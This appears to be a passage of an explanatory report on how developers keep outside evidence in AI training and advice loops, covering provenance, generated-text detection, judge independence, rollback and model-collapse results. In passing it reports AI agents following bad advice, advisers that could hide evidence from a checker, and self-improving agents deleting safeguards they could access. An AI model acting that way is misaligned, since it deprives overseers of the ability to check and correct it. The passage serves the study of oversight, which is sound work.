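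The experiment by Robinson and colleagues counts against a strong version of the opposing view. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes a layperson's attempt to settle an expert question directly as extremely unpromising. The AI agents were not laypeople in this sense, because they could usually tell that the recommended listing or code change was bad, but they followed the advice anyway. When a model has the knowledge and the relevant facts, a separate check can prevent much of the damage. However, the agents could see all four listings. An adviser that chose which listings to show them, or left out the line that revealed the scam, would have been much harder to catch, and the experiment did not test this.

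Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about an expert: the quality of the arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by those who can judge expertise, signs of bias, and the expert's past record. He considers the record perhaps the best of these. For ethical constraints, though, the record has a serious weakness, because it contains only the failures that someone noticed. In the dam example, the adviser flagged 70 violations with no false alarms, so its record looks perfect if nobody discovers the 30 it missed.

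An adviser's arguments are probably the weakest evidence of its reliability when both sides are language models, since the committed agents in Magistrali and Shani's experiment gained influence by adding a fixed, professional-sounding justification. Evidence of the adviser's bias is more useful. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A constrained system that knows what its adviser gains from a decision can at least check advice more carefully when it serves the adviser's interests.

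In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an adviser with a known bias can convey. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses their model to test language models as advisers. The adviser knows a number between 0 and 1. The listener wants to choose an action equal to that number, but the adviser wants the action to be higher by b. Suppose every number is equally likely and each party's loss grows with the square of the distance between the action and the one it prefers. If b is 0.1, the adviser can credibly say only whether the number is above or below 0.3, because it would have an incentive to exaggerate any finer claim. If b is 0.25 or more, it can convey nothing. A listener can therefore use somewhat biased advice if it knows the bias and expects the adviser to act on it, but a system that takes advice from unknown agents doesn't know their biases or whether they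 will act on them.

Agreement from a further adviser adds evidence only under certain conditions. Let X mean that the adviser passes a proposal, Y that a second system also passes it, and H that it keeps the rule. Goldman shows that the second verdict multiplies the odds of H by

P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

In the dam example, the odds that an accepted proposal keeps the rule are 900 to 30, or 30 to 1. The independent check passes every permitted proposal and 20% of the forbidden ones, so its approval multiplies the odds by five, to 150 to 1. The check that shares the adviser's blind spots passes everything the adviser passed, so its approval leaves the odds at 30 to 1. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower might, for instance,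 have good judgement about whom to follow. That could give a system some reason to trust a widely used adviser, but it would not reveal any of the 30 violations.

Another difficulty is that the constraint itself may be open to change. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) found in three experiments that they could easily modify a robot with ethical rules so that it behaved competitively or even aggressively. A robot that can predict which action will keep a person from harm can also predict which one will hurt them, and it needs only a different goal to choose the harmful one. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone can't prevent misuse and that robots need rules backed by law.

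The researchers changed the robot itself, so their result does not show that bad advice can corrupt a robot. The result is relevant when a system reads its priorities from a source that other systems can edit, such as a shared memory or instructions that agents revise. The dam's operators could keep the rule where no adviser can alter it, but they would still need someone to find out who is in the riverbed.

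Hardwig's account shows why another opinion may not meet that need. He writes that one person can rely on a second who relies on a third, but the chain is sound only if it ends with somebody who has the evidence. If a chain of advisers leads back to the dam system, it forms a closed loop, as the mushroom guides did, and never reaches anyone who has looked at the riverbed.

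## Ways to keep outside evidence in the loop

Just as the dam system needs a report from someone who has looked at the riverbed, a training loop needs evidence from outside the loop. A developer can meet this need at four points. Before training, the developer can choose the teacher and the data. Between rounds, people or tools can check what the model has generated. After a round, the developer can compare the new model with a fixed older one. Once a system is running, it can consult sources that don't depend on other AI systems.

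### Provenance records

A provenance record documents where training data came from. For generated data, it should name the model that wrote the text and any model that rewrote, filtered or graded it, since Tang and Yen found that a rewriter can influence the student as much as the original teacher does. The record also has to accompany the data, because a developer may need to know who supplied its supplier.

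Keeping such records takes little work when a developer generates its own data, but nobody can reconstruct most of this history for a web crawl. A developer can also store a file's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits them. A hash can prove that a file is unchanged, but not that a person wrote it.

The date is often the most useful part of the record. Text archived before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is mostly human-written, and a developer can keep it as a fixed reserve. This reserve protects rare content, but it lacks later discoveries, such as evidence that a medicine is dangerous.

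### Detecting generated text

Without records, a developer has to judge from the text itself. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that screens a collection before training. The tool measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then scores the collection by how far these measurements are from those of a human-written reference sample.

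In their tests, a randomly chosen generated document scored higher than a randomly chosen human one 81% to 97% of the time, depending on which model wrote it. But the tests used only 12 documents of each kind per model, and the models had at most 135 million weights. Current chatbots are far larger and write much more convincingly, so the scores would probably be less reliable at separating their text from human writing.

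The false alarm rate depended heavily on how the researchers set the threshold. Their first method was supposed to flag 5% of human documents, but it flagged 21% of the encyclopedic, legal and clinical ones. When they set the threshold with a separate sample of 100 clean documents, the rate was between 4% and 7% in all six fields. Most of the "human" documents in this test came from templates, so the rates for real contracts or medical notes could differ.

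Suppose a filter catches 90% of generated pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 24% of pages contain generated text, as Visokay and colleagues estimate, then out of every 1,000 pages the filter removes 216 of the 240 generated pages and 38 of the 760 human ones, leaving a set that is about 3% generated. If it wrongly flagged 21% of human pages, it would remove 160 of them. Repetitive, specialised writing is especially likely to look generated, so careless filtering could remove some of the uncommon human content that is most valuable to a loop.

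Myakala and colleagues saw a small version of this problem. They mixed eight invented facts with generated text, removed the highest-scoring parts of the collection, and trained a model on the rest. When they removed 75%, recall of the facts fell from 100% to 75% in one run and from 87.5% to 62.5% in another. The generated text had barely harmed recall before filtering, so the experiment could not show whether filtering helps.

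Screening a billion tokens took the equivalent of 3,700 to 7,000 hours on a single processor core. Running the compute-heavy step only on borderline text cut this by about 62%, and graphics processors would presumably cut it further. Even a perfect detector of model-written text would not show whether the model that wrote it was inclined to accept harm.

### Duties to mark content and disclose training data

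The law gives developers some help with provenance. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, gives systems that were already on the market some extra months to comply, so much new output may still be unmarked. Systems that only help with standard editing are also exempt. A mark has to show that content is artificial but doesn't have to identify the model, and paraphrasing can remove it from text.

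A separate duty comes closer to revealing which models another model learned from. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. On the European Commission's template, providers state whether they used AI to generate training data and, if so, which general-purpose models on the market they used. A reader could therefore follow the summaries from a student model to its teacher, and perhaps to the teacher's own teacher.

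This trail has several gaps. Generated text that a provider collected from the web counts as web data, and the summary lists the main domains it came from, not the models that wrote it. A model that only graded or filtered data may not appear. A company that distilled a competitor's model without permission has a reason to leave that model out. The summary also doesn't include the teacher model's results on any test of ethical behaviour.

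Rules elsewhere have similar limits. China has required visible labels and hidden metadata on generated content since September 2025. The metadata identifies the provider, but copying the text into a new document removes it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not which model produced it. These rules can help a developer exclude some generated text or identify a declared teacher, but they aren't enough to reconstruct a model's full ancestry.

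### Testing a teacher before using its data

A developer who knows which model is the teacher can test it directly. The tests should measure more than refusals, because Tang and Yen's harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers barely differed in their refusals.

Developers can't easily predict how much of a disposition will transfer by examining only the teacher, so they learn more by training a trial student. They train one copy of the intended student on the candidate teacher's answers and another on a trusted teacher's answers to the same questions, then compare the two. Comparing a single student before and after training can miss the transfer, as it did with imprinting.

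The comparison needs a fairly large test. To detect a difference of d between two rates near p, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, each student must face about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p) / d²

scenarios. For rates around 50%, this is about 390 scenarios for a difference of 10 percentage points and about 4,400 for 3 points. The developer must also repeat the training, since Tang and Yen's gaps varied by up to nine points between runs. A small data sample won't do either, because Dong and colleagues found that it can reveal no trait or the wrong one. The trial may therefore cost several times as much as the training run it is meant to protect. That is easier to justify for a teacher whose data will reach many later models.

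### Checks between rounds

A verifier can reject bad outputs before the next model learns from them. In programming, it can do this by running the code. *SpecForge* (2026) describes a self-improving coding system that generates its own feedback, and finds that a model's judgement of the code cannot replace the results of running it. The system may propose the test as long as something other than the model determines the result.

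Few ethical questions have a test like this. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the self-evolution trilemma, suggest two substitutes without testing either. The first is a set of fixed rules, such as banned keywords and a fact-checking database. It runs quickly and takes little compute, but it misses dangers nobody anticipated. For example, a keyword filter would not have caught the wording that carried dispositions between Tang and Yen's models.

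The other substitute is human review of a sample. People can recognise new kinds of harm, but only in the items they read. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 200 has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to read about 3,000, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on risky requests instead of sampling everything equally.

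A verifier also introduces its own errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that filtering improves a model at first, but that over many rounds the model converges on the verifier's estimate. Suppose the true average height is 170 cm, the verifier's estimate is 172 cm, and each round halves the model's distance from that estimate. A model that starts at 180 cm improves until it is about 2 cm off, but one that starts at 171 cm gets worse until it is also about 2 cm off.

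Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, try to use a small amount of early checking to guide later rounds. People or machines label the data from the first few rounds as good or bad, and a small network learns from those labels to select later data that move the model back towards the good examples. If the filter's effect is strong enough, the model's error shrinks without needing ever larger samples. The experiments used simple distributions and machine-made labels. A filter of this kind applied to ethics would preserve the judgements of the first rounds, including any that people later revised.

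### Measuring the independence of a check

A judge that learned from the same text as the model it checks is likely to share some of its misconceptions, so several such judges may add little evidence. One way to estimate how much they add is the effective number of judges,

n(eff) = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If errors are independent, ρ is zero and every judge counts fully. If all the judges make exactly the same errors, ρ is one and they count as a single judge.

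Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

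Better voting methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Kohli chose a third of the questions from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Counting those readings as errors would lower the models' accuracy, but it would not make their agreement more independent.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges of which of two answers is better. They used RewardBench, a general test of such judges, and PKU-SafeRLHF, the collection of safety preferences that Tang and Yen used for training. The last two columns show the percentage of majority votes that were right.

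| Judges | Number | Effective number, RewardBench | Effective number, safety | Vote correct, RewardBench | Vote correct, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 88.2 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 93.3 | 68.0 |
| All six leading models with the five small ones | 11 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 91.5 | 71.3 |

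Three leading models from three different companies counted as only 1.4 independent judges. On the safety questions, their majority vote was right less often than the three were on average (71%). Choosing judges from different companies therefore does not guarantee independence. Judges from the same model family made more similar errors than judges from different families on one dataset, but less similar errors on RewardBench.

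Adding the small models roughly doubled the effective number of independent models, because their errors had little in common with those of the leading models. But this independence did not make up for lower accuracy on RewardBench, where a vote among the three leading models from different companies was still more accurate than a vote among the more independent mixture.

To measure how independent its judges are, a developer needs cases with trusted answers and a record of which ones each judge gets wrong. Accurate judges require more cases, because they make few errors to compare. At 92% accuracy, a judge makes only 32 errors in 400 cases, and Hossain and colleagues could only narrow the correlation among the three leading models to between 0.42 and 0.68. The answers must also come from people who did not consult similar models, or the shared errors will end up in the answer key.

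### Checkpoints and rollback

After each round, a developer can compare the new model with a checkpoint, which is a saved earlier version, and go back to the checkpoint if the new model is worse. Wang and colleagues suggest going back whenever the new model's KL divergence from a safe baseline exceeds a threshold. Nobody can write down the distribution of human values, so in practice the baseline is the original model.

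A model can give three times as many harmful answers with hardly any change in KL divergence, so a developer should also repeat the tests of refusal and harm avoidance. The results have to be compared with those of a fixed model. If a developer instead accepts a loss of up to two percentage points relative to the previous round, a model that loses one point each round will pass every check and be 20 points worse after 20 rounds.

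*SAHOO* (2026) proposes pausing self-improvement when a risk score exceeds a threshold. Developers could set the threshold at a chosen percentile of the scores from a trial period. At the 95th percentile, a healthy system would trigger a pause in one round out of 20 and would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 independent rounds. Some bad rounds are also normal. In one of the paper's examples, a system with a 60% chance of improving in each round has only a 0.6% chance of improving ten times in a row. A developer who rolled back after every disappointing result would make little progress.

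An external score can show that the loop's own measure has stopped working. A survey of self-improvement by Chen and colleagues describes an autonomous system that trained a model with 30 billion weights over four rounds without human involvement. Its internal development score kept reaching new highs while its performance on an external target did not improve. That mismatch was the system's only sign of a problem, and it responded by changing its search and counting a misleadingly high internal score against a candidate.

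Rollback restores only what the developer saved. In the mushroom loop, suppose A's developer discovers the dangerous error and returns to an earlier version. B and C have already learned the error, so the next version of A will learn it again from C's field guide. The developer also has to remove the affected data and warn the other developers. Even in a single system, resuming the same training after a rollback may cause the same loss. The tests and the saved model should be stored where the system can't edit them, since self-improving agents have deleted safeguards they could access.

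### Outside evidence at run time

A running system can look for outside evidence before it acts. The dam system, for example, could check a water gauge and cameras along the riverbed. An adviser may suggest which camera to check, but the system has to get the picture from the camera itself. The operators should set the list of cameras in advance so that an adviser can't leave out the one that shows the school party. If two advisers rely on the same camera, their reports count as only one observation.

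Models that only reconsider their own answers tend to stop producing new ideas. Chen and colleagues describe the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round made the answers change substantially again.

*Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) suggests that the feedback also has to be relevant. The researchers let a system refine its answers until they almost stopped changing, then gave it outside feedback. Feedback about the specific item led most often to a burst of revision, after which the answers settled again. Mismatched feedback also changed the answers, but they settled less reliably. Both studies measured how much the answers changed, which doesn't establish that they became more accurate or more ethical.

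### How little outside evidence is enough

Chen and colleagues write that practical systems need not run in a completely closed loop, but that nobody has established how little outside evidence is enough to sustain improvement, which they call the "exchange rate". Several results give partial answers, and these vary widely.

At one extreme, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, prove that in some simple statistical models a single outside observation per round prevents collapse, however many generated samples accompany it. One of their examples is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as emergency calls per hour. If the true average is λ and each round includes m outside observations among a very large number of generated ones, their result implies that the estimated average keeps fluctuating around λ with a variance of

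λ / (2m).

A plain average of 2m real observations has the same variance. If the true average is five calls an hour, one outside observation per round prevents collapse but leaves a typical error of 1.6 calls, even with a million generated samples. Averaging the calls from two real hours would give the same error. Ten outside observations per round reduce it to 0.5 calls, and a hundred reduce it to 0.16.

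Storing outside evidence helps more than using it once. After 100 rounds, a developer who kept all 100 outside observations and averaged only those would have a typical error of 0.22 calls instead of 1.6. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large neural networks work under very different conditions, so their result does not mean one human document per round could preserve a language model.

In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) derive a ratio of human to generated data that keeps a model close to the human distribution. They suggest that this ratio should grow faster than n^2.5, where n is the number of possible outcomes. Ten times as many outcomes would require more than 316 times as much human data for each generated item.

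They describe this as a minimum, but their theorem shows only that such a ratio is enough. Suppose the model trains without error, generates text at a temperature of 1, and the rarest outcome has a probability of 10%. The theorem then requires more than 200 human items for every generated one. In this case, however, their own equation for the model's distribution θ reduces to

dθ/dt = μ(θ₀ − θ),

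where θ₀ is the human distribution and μ is the ratio of human to generated data. The model therefore returns to the human distribution for any μ above zero, only more slowly when μ is small. The true requirement can be far below the theorem's figure.

Other work confirms that no single safe share of generated data applies everywhere. Xie and Hu conclude that the upper limit depends on the task. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving, though continued improvement is a stricter standard than avoiding collapse.

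These results measure how well a model reproduces a distribution, not whether it refuses requests or avoids harm. The share of human data may matter less for those behaviors than what the data contain. If a tenth of the training examples come from people and 1% of those involve a dangerous request, only one example in 1,000 is human evidence about when to refuse.
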